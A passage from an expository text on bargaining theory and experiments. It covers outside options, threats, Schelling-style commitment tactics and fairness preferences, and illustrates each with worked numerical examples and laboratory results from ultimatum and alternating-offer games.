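Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An Outside Option Experiment*, tested the two rules by comparing the deals their subjects reached with each rule's forecast. The conventional forecast treated the outside option as the disagreement point in Nash's solution. The other came from an analysis of optimal play, and implied that the option would be irrelevant unless a bargainer would otherwise leave to take it. The forecast based on optimal play performed well compared with the conventional one.

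An even split when the outside option is small is only weak support for the principle, since people who like equal shares would choose it too. Outside options worth more than half the total provide a sharper test. If one is worth 600 out of 1,000, its holder would reject an even split, and would get 600 under one rule and 800 under the other.

Later experiments were less favourable to the theory. Kahn and Murnighan (1993), in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, varied the subjects' discount factors, their outside options, the chance that the talks would end, and who moved first. The results largely refuted the theory's predictions, and many of the outcomes were inefficient. Subjects without an outside option demanded more than predicted, and those with one seemed to expect this. Even so, the more the predictions for two situations differed, the more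 behaviour tended to differ between them.

In *The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2017), subjects earned their disagreement payoffs instead of being given them. In about a quarter of cases, one subject's disagreement payoff was more than half of the sum at stake, so an equal split would have left that person worse off than no deal. The subjects still made less use of a strong position than theory predicts. Alternatives seem to affect what people get in the laboratory, but neither rule gives a reliable estimate of how much.

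### Who can leave, and when

The outside option principle depends on when the seller can leave. In the game described above, she can leave only after refusing an offer from the buyer, so the buyer always has a last chance to save the deal, as Adamuz Peña notes. If she could instead leave as soon as the buyer refused her price, her offer would be final.

In *Rubinstein bargaining with two-sided outside options*, Ponsati and Sakovics (1998) let either party leave after any refusal, including a refusal of its own offer. They found a continuum of equilibria, even when leaving brings both parties nothing.

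Suppose the seller asks for the full 1,000 and says she will end the talks if the buyer refuses. She would get nothing by leaving, so her threat is credible only if she also expects to get nothing by staying. She may expect that, because if she stays it is the buyer's turn, and he can demand the full 1,000 with the same threat. In that case she loses nothing by leaving, and he may as well accept her demand. If she instead expects to gain by staying, her threat is not credible and she has to offer him more. Either expectation can be correct, because each party's best move depends on what both expect to happen next.

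With a discount factor of 0.99, a seller who makes the first offer can end up with anything from 10 to 1,000. If she has the dealer's offer of 300, the range is 307 to 1,000. In some equilibria, the parties also spend a long time making offers that neither expects the other to accept before they agree.

The range is narrower in the case Shaked analysed in 1994, where only one party can leave, and only after its own offer is refused. Suppose the buyer makes the first offer, and the seller can leave only when the buyer turns down one of her offers. By the formulas that Cunyat reports, an outside option worth less than about 493 has no effect, as the principle implies, but one worth 600 can bring her anything from 606 to 990. In this game, the principle is therefore fairly reliable for poor alternatives but can greatly understate the value of good ones.

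These results make it hard to say in general what an alternative is worth. If the buyer can call out a better price as the seller reaches the door, he needs to offer only slightly more than the dealer does. If the seller can hang up the phone as soon as he says no, she may do much better.

The value of an alternative may also change during the talks. Cunyat describes a model by Rubio in which a good alternative on a single future date is enough to affect the price today. Suppose the dealer will pay 5,600, but only in one week, ten weeks from now. The buyer knows he would have to match this offer that week. Working backwards from then, he has to offer the seller about 590 at the start, although she has no alternative yet.

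In other cases, the parties' own offers change their alternatives. For instance, an arbitrator may consider what each side has already conceded. If the seller lowers her price from 5,900 to 5,700, she makes arbitration more attractive to the buyer. Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel found that this can lead both sides to concede gradually.

An outside option can even harm the party that has it. A buyer who doesn't value the van highly may delay his reply to show that he won't pay much. Wickelgren (2009), in *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, found that a seller who can end the talks and sell elsewhere can do worse, because that option limits the buyer's ability to use delay as a signal.

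### Choosing a threat

The parties may also be able to choose what happens if they fail to agree. In Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), each party first announces a threat that it must carry out if there is no deal. The two threats determine the disagreement point. The parties then make demands, and the outcome is Nash's solution measured from that point.

When the parties are dividing money, the seller's gain is

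(1,000 + d1 − d2) / 2

where d1 and d2 are what the threats would leave the seller and the buyer with. Only the difference between d1 and d2 matters, so a threat that would hurt the seller is still worth making if it would hurt the buyer more.

Suppose she could sell the van to the buyer's main business rival. She would lose 100 compared with keeping it, and the buyer would lose 300 in trade. Threatening this would raise her gain from 500 to 600. The buyer might be able to respond with a threat of his own, such as a complaint to the local paper that would cost him 50 and her 250. With both threats in place, each would lose 350 if they failed to agree, and the split would return to 500 each.

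When one party finds a better threat, it gains what the other loses. Nash therefore treated the choice of threats as a zero-sum game and showed that it leads to a single split, even when each party has many threats to choose from. In equilibrium the parties always agree, so neither carries out its threat.

The outside option principle would rule out most such threats. If the talks failed, the seller would rather keep the van than sell it to the rival at a loss, and the buyer knows this. Nash recognised that people generally would not want to carry out their threats, and assumed that something would compel them to.

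## Third answer: the party that can tie its own hands gets more

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, asked how a bargainer could make it impossible to back down, and why anyone would want to.

His example is a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house. The buyer wants the seller to believe that he will pay no more than $16,000, but she knows he would pay more. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. The seller must choose between $16,000 and no sale. If she would sell for less than $16,000, she does best to accept, and he never pays the forfeit.

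The bet is a commitment, an act that prevents a party from accepting less than it has demanded or penalizes it for doing so. It makes the buyer worse off if he gives way, without making him more patient or giving him a better alternative. Schelling concluded that weakness is often strength in bargaining. A party that is richer or better able to bear losses may even do worse, because the other party knows that it can absorb the loss from conceding.

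Schelling thought that a bargain ends when one party makes a last concession because it expects the other to concede nothing more. The parties' reservation prices alone don't determine where they stop, but a commitment can, because the party that made it can't concede any further. Schelling compared this to the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", under which courts ask who was last able to prevent an accident. A driver who speeds up until he can't stop leaves that chance to the other driver, who has to yield.

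### What a commitment needs

The bet works only if the seller knows about it. If she doesn't, she may hold out for $18,000 and lose the sale, and the buyer will have given up his flexibility for nothing.

The bet must also be impossible to undo. The seller could offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer, threatening otherwise to sell for $16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing. The third party would do well to take the money, and the bargaining would be back where it started. Schelling thought most contractual commitments have this weakness. They hold only if the third party is hard to reach or has a reason never to renegotiate.

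Finally, the buyer has to commit before the seller does. Schelling imagined a society where the words "cross my heart" are absolutely binding. Whoever first names a price with these words wins, because the other can only take it or leave it. If the two bargain by post, each may sign a binding letter before the other's arrives, and then there is no sale. A party known to be unreachable has an advantage, since no letter can deter it. If only some people can bind themselves, they have an advantage over everyone who can't.

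Real bargainers have no such oath, so they use whatever they can find:

- A union that wants $2 an hour may persuade its members that negotiators who get much less are incompetent. The negotiators would then lose their positions by settling for $1.60, and the employer knows it.
- A party that has many other negotiations to come can stake its reputation on standing firm in this one. Both its demand and the final terms must be public, so the other side may insist on secrecy.
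- A party can tie its demand to a principle. It is hard to seem immovable about $2.07½ an hour, but easier if that figure follows from a rule about the cost of living.
- A party can send an agent whose instructions it can't change in time.

The other side can often weaken these commitments. If an employer replaces part of a pay rise with benefits that are hard to value, the union's members can't tell exactly how far their negotiators have retreated. An employer may even help the union find an excuse for retreating. The union's original commitment is also less convincing if the employer can see such an excuse in advance. A party may also pretend to be more committed than it is.

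Schelling supported his argument with examples rather than systematic evidence, and admitted that an observer can seldom tell whether a party is using the tactic on purpose. He later recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he had the idea in graduate school and then saw it in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. He did not think everyone could use it, because there is no simple, universal way to commit. Who benefits depends on who can commit, how, and whether the other side will notice.

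### When both parties can commit

The game in which the van's seller and buyer each write down a demand is a simple model of commitment, because neither can change what they have written. If the buyer could see the seller's demand before writing his own, she could write 999 and he would do best to write 1, so going first would get her almost everything.

If they write their demands at the same time, any two demands that add up to 1,000 are an equilibrium, as before. It is also an equilibrium for both to demand the full 1,000 and get nothing, because neither can gain by asking for less when the other has demanded everything. Nash and Schelling disagreed about how likely such a stalemate was. Nash showed that if the parties are slightly unsure how large the surplus is, one efficient equilibrium stands out. Schelling expected that parties who were unsure about each other's commitments would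 often reach a stalemate.

The model with written demands leaves out that both parties would want to back down once they saw that their demands conflicted. Later models differ mainly in whether the parties can back down and how much they lose if they do.

### Commitments that may fail

In *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982), the economist Vincent Crawford turned Schelling's argument into a game with two stages. First, the parties make their demands at the same time. If the demands conflict, each party privately learns how much it would lose by backing down, then decides whether to do so. For example, a union's negotiators might learn whether their members would forgive a compromise.

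Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with uncertain commitment*, gives a simpler version that we can apply to the van. Suppose each party has a 40% chance of being stuck, meaning that backing down would cost it more than the whole surplus. Otherwise it can back down for free. If only one party is stuck, the other gives way. If neither is stuck, both give way and meet in the middle. If both are stuck, there is no sale.

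The parties could avoid all risk by asking for 500 each. But suppose the buyer asks for 500 and the seller asks for 750:

- There is a 16% chance that both are stuck, and she gets nothing.
- There is a 24% chance that only she is stuck, and she gets 750.
- There is a 24% chance that only he is stuck, and she gets 500.
- There is a 36% chance that neither is stuck, and she gets 625.

On average she gets 525, which is more than she would get by asking for half. The buyer can reason the same way. In one equilibrium, both ask for 700, the sale fails 16% of the time, and each gains only 420 on average. Neither can do better by changing only their own demand. For example, a party that asked for 500 while the other asked for 700 would get 336.

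Dutta proves that if the chance of being stuck is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of impasse. If the chance is high, the parties can usually avoid impasse, because asking for too much becomes too dangerous. So two rational parties who know each other's reservation prices may still fail to agree if they don't know which of them will be able to retreat. This differs from the usual explanation for failed deals, that people hide their limits.

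The result depends on backing down carrying either no penalty or a prohibitive one. Dutta also studies penalties that can take any value in between. If both parties turn out to face the same penalty, and learn its size almost exactly before deciding whether to back down, the impasse disappears. A higher demand then makes it harder for the other party to back down, which discourages both from asking for too much.

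### When backing down has a known price

In *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic*, Muthoo (1996) studied parties who know in advance what a retreat would cost them. They again make their demands at the same time, and their payoffs depend on Nash's solution and the costs of retreating. Muthoo proved that under certain assumptions about these costs there is only one equilibrium, in which a party's share rises with its marginal cost of backing down (the cost of giving up one more unit).

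The simplest case is one in which each unit of retreat costs the seller k1 and the buyer k2. If conflicting demands lead to a compromise at Nash's solution, the seller's share of the surplus is

(1 + k1) / (2 + k1 + k2)

If k1 and k2 are equal, the parties split the surplus evenly. If retreating costs the seller 3 per unit and the buyer 1, the seller gets two-thirds, or about 667. She can't do better by asking for 700. The compromise would then give her about 679, but retreating would cost her more than 60, leaving her with 617. Both parties therefore make demands that add up to exactly the surplus. As with Schelling's bet, the penalty affects the split even though nobody pays it.

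Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, shows why a party should avoid demanding too much. Suppose a buyer and a seller are dividing 1,000. The buyer has demanded 500 and loses an extra 1 for every unit he concedes. If the seller demands 600, he can concede 100, receive 400 and keep 300 after the loss. If she demands 800, he would have to concede 300 to receive only 200, which would leave him worse off than no deal. Her higher demand therefore commits him to standing firm.

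In Dutta's model, parties who fail to agree can make new demands in the next round. If they always drop a plan that both would rather abandon, they agree at once, and their possible agreements narrow to a single split as the penalty for conceding becomes extremely large for both. That split depends on the relative size of their penalties and on their discount factors, so patience still matters when the parties compete to commit.

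### Attempts to take everything

Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen reached a much bleaker conclusion with a 2008 model. *Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information* (Miettinen, 2022) reviews it along with later work. In the model, a party that tries to commit bears a small cost, and if the attempt fails, the party is free to accept any offer. Suppose that attempts succeed nine times out of ten, and that two uncommitted parties split the surplus evenly.

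The seller has no reason to commit to 500. If the buyer has committed to 500, she can get the other 500 by staying flexible, and she saves the cost of committing. But if she stays flexible, the buyer does better by trying to commit to the full 1,000. Her best reply is then to try to commit to the full 1,000 too. If she stayed flexible, she would get 500 if his attempt failed and nothing if it succeeded, or 50 on average. If she also tries to commit, she gets 95 on average, because she has a 9% chance of getting 1,000 when only her attempt succeeds and a 1% chance of getting 500 when both fail.

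So both try to take everything, and the talks collapse 81% of the time. Together they gain only 190 of the 1,000 on average, before subtracting the cost of trying. More reliable commitments make this worse. If attempts succeeded 99% of the time, the talks would collapse 98% of the time.

This is hard to believe as a forecast of ordinary bargaining, and Miettinen himself considers such nearly perfect commitment power unlikely. Dutta objects that the model forces both parties to back down when both attempts to commit fail, whereas a party free to choose would stand firm if it expected the other to back down.

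The result also changes if one party sees the other's attempt before choosing. Miettinen describes papers by Li and by Chung and Wood in which the party that goes first leaves the other just enough to make a counter-commitment too risky. With the numbers above, 56 of the 1,000 would do. The parties then agree, but if the first party's attempt succeeds, the split is almost as uneven as in Schelling's example. If the second party can't see exactly how much the first demanded, conflict can return.

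At the other extreme, commitments may almost never succeed. Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* shows that as both parties' power to commit approaches zero, the outcome approaches the weighted version of Nash's solution. So a small chance of being able to commit isn't enough to get a party most of the surplus.

Ellingsen and Miettinen later studied commitments that wear off over time. With such commitments, the parties agree after a delay and on more equal terms. Miettinen sees some support for this in Kiefer's finding that American labour disputes don't become more likely to end as they go on. By contrast, models in which parties hide information from each other predict either that settlement becomes more likely over time or that the dispute is short. But the evidence is mixed, since Fenn and Rickman found that settlement did become more likely over time in British health insurance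 claims.

### Commitments that soon expire

In Ellingsen and Miettinen's 2008 model, the parties can commit only before the talks begin. Miettinen and Perea (2015), in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, let them commit before every offer in a version of Rubinstein's game with a limited number of rounds. The two parties choose their commitments at the same time, at a small cost that rises with the share they insist on. If they fail to agree, the commitments lapse and they choose new ones for the next offer.

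Suppose both parties have a discount factor of 0.90 a week. It is the seller's turn to make an offer, and if the buyer refuses it, they will get 500 each a week later, which is worth 450 to each now. Without commitments, she would offer him 450 and keep 550. But if he can commit to refusing anything below 550, she offers him exactly 550, because the 450 she keeps is as good for her as waiting.

The seller gains nothing by making a commitment. She already chooses the offer, so she can ask for any share without paying to commit to it. Her commitment also couldn't deter the buyer from making one, since he can't see hers until he has made his own. The power to commit therefore helps only the party that responds to the offer.

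When there are many rounds and committing costs almost nothing, this reverses the split in Rubinstein's game. If both parties have a discount factor of 0.90, the party that makes the first offer gets 474 instead of 526. They still agree at once. The responder's advantage is only as large as the usual advantage of making the first offer, and it shrinks towards zero as the time between offers gets shorter. A party that wants a much larger share needs a commitment that lasts beyond the next offer.

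### Commitment in the laboratory

Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, gave people commitments that could not fail or be revoked. They started with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can only accept or refuse. The sum was 12 euros, and if the pair failed to agree, the proposer received 2 euros and the responder nothing, so the surplus from agreeing was 10 euros.

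The experiment had 288 participants, all students at the university in Jena, Germany. Each played 16 rounds in the same role, with a new partner every time, in one of three versions of the game:

- In the ordinary ultimatum game, the responder set a minimum acceptable offer that the proposer couldn't see.
- In the unilateral version, the proposer saw the responder's minimum before making an offer, and the responder could not go below it.
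- In the simultaneous version, both players committed to a minimum at the same time, and both then saw the two commitments before the proposer made an offer.

If players care only about their own money, the proposer should take all 12 euros in the ordinary game. In the unilateral version, the responder should commit to 10 and leave the proposer 2, the amount the proposer would get without a deal. The simultaneous version has many equilibria, like the game with written demands. But a proposer who is even slightly unsure what the responder will do should stay flexible and then offer whatever the responder has insisted on. Chlaß and Miettinen therefore predicted that responders would commit to 10 in the simultaneous version too.

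No responder committed to 10 in either version. The average commitment was about 6.4 euros, slightly more than half. By the end of the simultaneous version, nearly all players in both roles were committing to 5 or 6. In the ordinary game, proposers asked for more as they gained experience, and about 80% of their late proposals would have given them more than half.

The table compares what Chlaß and Miettinen predicted the players would earn with their estimates for the end of the session, in euros per round:

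| Version of the game | Predicted earnings: proposer, responder | Estimated earnings: proposer, responder |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ultimatum game | 12, 0 | 5.9, 3.6 |
| Only the responder can commit | 2, 10 | 5.7, 5.9 |
| Both can commit | 2, 10 | about 6, about 6 |

Responders earned about 2.3 euros more per round when they could commit. Proposers lost almost nothing, because they gave up more in each deal but lost fewer deals. By the end of the session, agreement was 21 percentage points more likely than in the ordinary game if only responders could commit, and 26 points more likely if both could. In the late rounds with commitments, almost every negotiation ended in a deal. Chlaß and Miettinen write in their conclusion that responders earned more than proposers when only responders could commit, but their analysis found no significant difference.

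The paper considers four explanations for the modest commitments. A dislike of unequal outcomes would pull everyone towards half, but it doesn't explain why responders who could commit asked for so much less than proposers did in the ordinary game, even though the two positions were nearly mirror images. Another explanation is that people make mistakes, more often when a mistake loses them little. That could explain the responders' choices, but not why proposers in the simultaneous version also committed to half when they would have done better to wait.

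Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity fits better. In their model, people become spiteful towards someone who has made it impossible for them to get an equal share. Suppose a spiteful proposer values a deal at their own earnings minus two-thirds of the responder's. If the responder commits to 7 euros, the proposer would earn 5 but value the deal at only about 0.33, so they prefer the 2 euros they get without a deal. If the responder commits to 6, an equal share is still possible, so the proposer feels no spite and they agree. A responder in the ordinary game has no 2 euros to fall back on, and with the same degree of spite would accept an offer of 4.

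The remaining explanation is that people care how many real choices each player has. A responder who commits takes some choices away from the proposer, and may hold back to avoid taking too many. Chlaß and Miettinen found some support for this in a questionnaire on moral reasoning. In the ordinary game, responders who reasoned more in terms of equal rights set higher minimums, although this link seemed to weaken with experience. Both explanations are plausible, but neither is settled. For instance, Chlaß and Miettinen chose two-thirds because it fits their data well.

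The experiment supports only part of Schelling's claim. Commitments helped responders, and proposers usually gave way. But Schelling also argued that a party able to commit could push the price to the point most favourable to itself, and responders didn't try to. The rules of the game enforced their commitments, so weak commitments can't be the reason. Schelling allowed for one exception, a seller so enraged that she would keep the house out of spite. Responders may have asked for only about half because they expected proposers to reject larger demands out of spite too.

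People also don't always commit as firmly as they could. In *Pre-Commitment in Bargaining with Endogenous Credibility*, Chen, Wang and Zong (2023) let responders choose a minimum offer and the penalty they would pay for accepting less. Fewer than 40% chose a penalty large enough to make their minimum fully credible, even though proposers were more likely to give way to those who did.

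## Fourth answer: ideas of fairness keep the split near equal

On the fourth view, people often refuse a share they find insulting, even when accepting would bring them more money. The other three answers mostly assume they would accept. Bargainers expect such refusals, so they avoid making insulting offers. Almost everyone accepts an equal split, so it becomes the usual settlement, and an advantage in patience, alternatives or commitment shifts the split only a little.

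The simplest test is the ultimatum game, which Chlaß and Miettinen used as the starting point for their commitment experiment. In its usual form, the proposer makes a single offer, and both players get nothing if the responder refuses it. If both cared only about money, the proposer would offer the smallest possible amount and the responder would accept.

Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze tried this in 1982 with sums of up to 10 German marks. As Falk recounts in *Bargaining experiments*, the proposers offered 37% on average, and a third offered half. When they played again a week later, the average fell to 32%, and 5 of the 21 responders refused. Proposers in later experiments offered more. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, collected 875 offers from several countries. Of these, 71% were between 40% and 50% of the sum, and fewer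 than 4% were below 20%.

### The price of an insult

Fehr and Schmidt explain these results by assuming that some people dislike unequal outcomes, and dislike them more when they are the ones who get less. In a deal between two people, a person who receives x while the other receives y values the outcome at

x − α(y − x) if the other gets more, and

x − β(x − y) if the other gets less.

Here α measures how much the person minds being behind, and β how much the person minds being ahead. (This α is unrelated to the bargaining power in Nash's weighted product.) For someone who cares only about their own money, α and β are both zero.

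Suppose the van's buyer has an α of 1, and the seller's final offer would leave him 300 of the 1,000 surplus. She would get 700, which is 400 more than he would, so he values the deal at 300 − 400, or −100. He refuses, because without a deal neither gains anything and he values that at zero. If her offer left him 350, she would get 650, so he would value the deal at 350 − 300, or 50, and accept.

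To find the lowest share he will accept, write s for his share of the surplus. The seller gets 1 − s, so she is ahead by 1 − 2s. He is indifferent when s = α(1 − 2s), which gives

s = α / (1 + 2α)

He insists on a quarter of the surplus if his α is 0.5, a third if it is 1, and four-ninths if it is 4. However much he minds being behind, he never insists on more than half.

The seller usually can't see his α. To match the refusals in ultimatum games, Fehr and Schmidt suggest that 30% of people have an α of zero, 30% have 0.5, 30% have 1 and 10% have 4. A seller who cared only about money would then face these choices:

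| Gain she offers the buyer | Chance that he accepts | Her average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing | 30% | 300 |
| 250 | 60% | 450 |
| 333 | 90% | 600 |
| 444 | 100% | 556 |

Her best offer is a third of the surplus, even though she doesn't care about fairness and three in ten buyers would accept almost nothing. A seller whose β is above one half would offer 500 anyway, and Fehr and Schmidt put 40% of people in that group.

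They chose these percentages to fit the ultimatum game, so the fit there doesn't test the theory. A different game provides a better test. In one experiment, run with the same incentives in four countries, nine proposers made offers to a single responder, who could accept only the best one. Within about six rounds, the responder was getting almost everything. Fehr and Schmidt's formula implies this result for all values of α and β, because a proposer who holds back can't make the outcome more equal when someone else will make a better offer.

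Other experiments suggest that proposers are motivated more by fear of refusal than by generosity. Falk describes one by Gary Bolton and Rami Zwick in which a responder who refused gave up only their own share, while the proposer kept the rest. In the last five rounds, every proposer made the lowest offer that theory predicts. Generosity still plays some part, since many people give something even when the recipient has no say. In one such experiment, about a fifth gave half.

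### Anger as a commitment

A buyer with an α of 1 is willing to lose money out of resentment. But if the seller knows this, the buyer gets 333, while a buyer known to care only about money gets almost nothing. Like Schelling's bet, the first buyer's resentment makes accepting a low offer worse for him than refusing it.

The economist Robert Frank developed this idea in *Passions Within Reason* (1988), arguing that emotions such as anger can serve as commitments. Revenge brings no material gain once someone has received an insulting offer, so a purely calculating person would drop the threat. A person who takes offence easily will carry it out, and so receives fewer insulting offers. This would explain how a quick temper could leave someone better off over a lifetime, despite the losses it causes.

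Anger meets two of Schelling's conditions for a commitment quite well. A person has it before the talks begin, and the other party can't easily bribe them out of it. A further condition is that the other party knows about it, which is harder to meet because people can pretend to be angrier than they are. If a proposer underestimates the responder's temper, both lose the deal, as happened in about a quarter of Güth's repeated games.

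Rotemberg's model in *Minimally Acceptable Altruism and the Ultimatum Game* assumes that people become angry with anyone who shows too little concern for others. He finds that it explains the many even splits with more plausible assumptions about people's feelings than Fehr and Schmidt's model requires. In his model, a low offer offends the responder more because it shows that the proposer cares too little about others than because it is unequal.

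### A game in which the first party should get 84

In the ultimatum game, one party makes a single final offer, so the game can't show whether patience matters. Ochs and Roth (1989) ran an experiment with several rounds of offers, in which the players' money lost value at different rates.

In one version, two players divide 100 points. The first player makes the offer in rounds one and three, and the second makes it in round two. If they don't agree by the end of round three, both get nothing. With each new round, a point keeps 60% of its value for the first player and 40% for the second, so their discount factors are 0.6 and 0.4.

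Players who care only about money can work backwards from the end:

- In round three, the first player can keep all 100 points, since the second would otherwise get nothing.
- In round two, those 100 points are worth 60 to the first player. The second therefore has to offer 60 and keeps 40.
- In round one, those 40 points are worth 16 to the second player. The first therefore offers 16 and keeps 84.

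If there are only two rounds, the second player makes the last offer and could keep all 100 points. With a discount factor of 0.4, those points are worth 40 to that player in round one, so the first player should offer 40. If the second player's discount factor is 0.6, the first player should offer 60.

Heggedal and McKay (2024), in *Supplementary information for Discounting in finite-time bargaining experiments*, report a repeat of these three versions with students in Oslo and Copenhagen. In both experiments, each student played ten games. The table shows the average number of points that the first player offered:

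| Version | Predicted offer | Ochs and Roth, first game | Ochs and Roth, tenth game | Heggedal and McKay, all games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three rounds, factors 0.6 and 0.4 | 16 | 46.8 | 43.9 | 43.4 |
| Two rounds, factors 0.6 and 0.4 | 40 | 49.1 | 47.8 | 42.3 |
| Two rounds, factors 0.6 and 0.6 | 60 | 46.3 | 49.9 | 45.4 |

In theory, the offers should differ by as much as 44 points. By the tenth of Ochs and Roth's games, they were in the predicted order but only 6 points apart. In the repeat, players offered slightly more in the three-round version than in the similar two-round one, although the theory predicted they would offer much less.

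Another of Ochs and Roth's versions had two rounds and gave both players a discount factor of 0.4. According to Falk, the offers settled close to the predicted 40. The first player's discount factor should make no difference in a two-round game, but when Ochs and Roth raised it to 0.6, the offers were again about half. The close match in the first case was therefore probably a coincidence.

The players' refusals were even harder to explain by money alone. In 760 games, 16% of second players refused the first offer, and 81% of those who refused then proposed a deal that would give them less than they had just turned down. In the three-round version, a second player who refuses more than 40 points will end up with less, because even all 100 points in round two are worth only 40 to that player. Heggedal and McKay counted 32 refusals of a first offer in their three-round version, and after 31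 of them the second player made a counter-offer worth less to that player than the offer just refused.

Fehr and Schmidt's formula can explain this. Suppose the first player offers 35 points and keeps 65. The second refuses and asks for 60 points in round two, leaving 40 for the first. Because points lose value at a different speed for each player, both shares are now worth 24. The second player has given up 11 to be equal instead of 30 behind. Under the formula, this is worthwhile for anyone with an α above about 0.37, which would be 70% of people by Fehr and Schmidt's estimate.

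### When refusing makes the gap wider

Some experiments have produced very unequal splits between two people. In *Gaming with Fairness*, Zwick and Mak compare two experiments that Amnon Rapoport, Eythan Weg and Dan Felsenthal published in 1990. Both used Rubinstein's rules, with no fixed deadline.

In one experiment, pairs divided 60 Israeli shekels, and the money lost value each round. The first player should have received 91% when the discount factors were 0.90 for the first player and 0.50 for the second, and 18% when they were reversed. Instead, the first player's average share was lower in the first case than in the second, and a forecast of equal payoffs was much more accurate.

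In the other, the pairs divided 30 shekels and each player paid a fixed sum for every extra round. In one condition, each extra round cost one player 0.1 shekels and the other 2.5. Rubinstein's theory predicts that the player with the lower cost will take everything or nearly everything. After some practice the players broadly followed this prediction, though it seems the less believable of the two.

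Zwick and Mak attribute the difference to how a refusal changes the gap between the players' payoffs. When money loses value over time, a player who keeps refusing eventually brings both payoffs close to zero, which makes them nearly equal. When each round costs a fixed sum, the player with the higher cost falls another 2.4 shekels behind with every refusal, so a player who dislikes being behind has one more reason to give in.

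An experiment by Weg and Zwick supports this. Pairs divided $20, and each round cost one player $0.10 and the other $2. In some games, either player could also quit, leaving both with only the costs they had already paid. In theory the option to quit is worthless, because quitting gives up any chance of a gain. But it let the weaker player stop the gap in costs from growing.

By the third game, when the low-cost player made the first offer and nobody could quit, that player got at least 80% of the money in 59% of games. When players could quit, no low-cost player got that much. High-cost players quit only four times in 108 games, so the option's main effect was to make low-cost players ask for less.

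People are also less willing to insist on fairness when it costs them more. Zwick and Chen had pairs of players bargain over 50 Hong Kong dollars and varied each player's cost per round. The high-cost players made fewer losing counter-offers as their own cost rose, and more as the other player's cost rose. In Rubinstein's theory, only who has the lower cost should matter, but the subjects also responded to the size of the difference.

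These results limit the fourth answer, because a dislike of unequal shares protects the weaker party only if that party can make the outcome more equal by refusing and is willing to accept what it loses by doing so. The van's buyer is in a fairly strong position if a failed sale leaves both sides with nothing, but in a much weaker one if he is paying a lawyer by the hour and the seller isn't.

### Making people wait for their money

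In most laboratory tests of patience, the experimenter reduces the sum each round instead of making the players wait, and they collect their money at the end of the session. The players therefore have to calculate a loss of value that people waiting for real money would feel.

Paola Manzini (2001) used real delays. She first measured how much each subject discounted money a month away. The subjects then played a two-round bargaining game. An agreement in the first round paid out the next day, and one in the second paid out a month later. The players who made the first offer knew their partner's discount factor, but their offers barely depended on it. According to Kim and colleagues, she concluded that bargaining had drawn people's attention away from time altogether.

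Kim and colleagues gave otherwise similar people different delays, rather than relying on measures of their patience. The participants were 348 students at the University of California, Irvine, who bargained in pairs over $50 by taking turns to make offers. The bargaining took minutes, but each refusal postponed the eventual payment by a week for some players and a month for others. Both players knew both delays. Each refusal also carried a 25% chance of ending the game with nothing for either player.

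Each student played ten games, with a new random pairing each time, and was paid for one of them. In the main version, each weekly player faced a monthly player. In a second version, both players' payments came a further week later, even if they agreed at once. In a third, both were weekly players, but only one had the extra week. The table gives the average share that players demanded in their opening proposals:

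| Pairing | Average opening demands |
|---|---|
| Weekly against monthly | 54.1% and 52.1% |
| Weekly against monthly, both with an extra week | 53.2% and 53.2% |
| Weekly against weekly with an extra week | 51.9% and 53.3% |

In the main version, the weekly players demanded more than the monthly players, as theory predicts. The difference is too consistent to be chance, and it grew with experience, from less than 1 percentage point in the first five games to about 3 in the last five. The weekly players were also much less likely to propose an equal split, but around half of all opening proposals still offered one.

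The weekly players' higher demands probably did not earn them more money either. Their partners accepted 95.5% of equal splits, so a weekly player who always proposed one could have expected at least $23.88. The weekly players averaged $23.76, because their partners often refused larger demands.

Fairness is probably not the only reason the effect was so small. Both players faced the same 25% chance of losing everything, and a shared risk like this weakens the advantage of patience in Rubinstein's model too. Suppose a week's wait costs people 1% of a payment's value and a month's wait about 4%. Without the risk, a weekly player who went first should get about 80% of the money, and a monthly player who went first about 20%. With the risk, the figures are about 60% and 55%. The predicted gap is 5 percentage points, compared with the 2 or 3 that Kim and colleagues observed. If people are more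 impatient than this, the predicted gap is larger and the shortfall is harder to explain without fairness.

Kim and colleagues also measured the patience of some of their subjects after the games. More patient people tended to demand more, but the link was very weak. In this experiment, a player's demand depended much more on the delays that both players could see than on the player's own patience.

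#### Signs of present bias

The third pairing tests whether people discount the future at a steady rate. If they do, an extra week's delay on every payment should not change a player's demands, because it reduces the value of all the player's possible payments by the same proportion. But the weekly player with the extra week's delay demanded more than the weekly player without it.

Present bias, the tendency to mind a delay more if it starts now, would explain this. A player without the extra week who refuses an offer gives up money today for money next week, while a player with the extra week gives up money next week for money the week after. Refusing therefore hurts the player with the extra week less, despite the longer wait to be paid. Players with the extra week were also more likely to refuse an equal split (8% did, against 2% of those without it).

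The second pairing supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. When nobody could be paid immediately, weekly and monthly players demanded the same amount on average. The weekly players showed a small advantage only among proposals that asked for more than half.

The third pairing has another possible explanation. If one player is paid today and the other next week, an equal split of the money isn't quite an equal deal, and some players may have demanded more to make up for the wait. Kim and colleagues doubt that this accounts for the whole difference. If it did, many players who could be paid immediately should have offered their partner more than half, but by the last five games only 4% of their proposals did so. The difference between the two groups' demands also narrowed over the ten games, so the evidence for present bias is weaker than the evidence that patience has some effect.

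### Would practice or higher stakes change this?

Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton thought early experimenters had given up on the theory too soon. In 1985, they ran a two-round game over 100 pence, in which a refusal cut the sum to 25 pence. The predicted opening offer was 25 pence. Proposers most often offered 50 in the first game, but when the responders became proposers in a second game, they most often offered 25.

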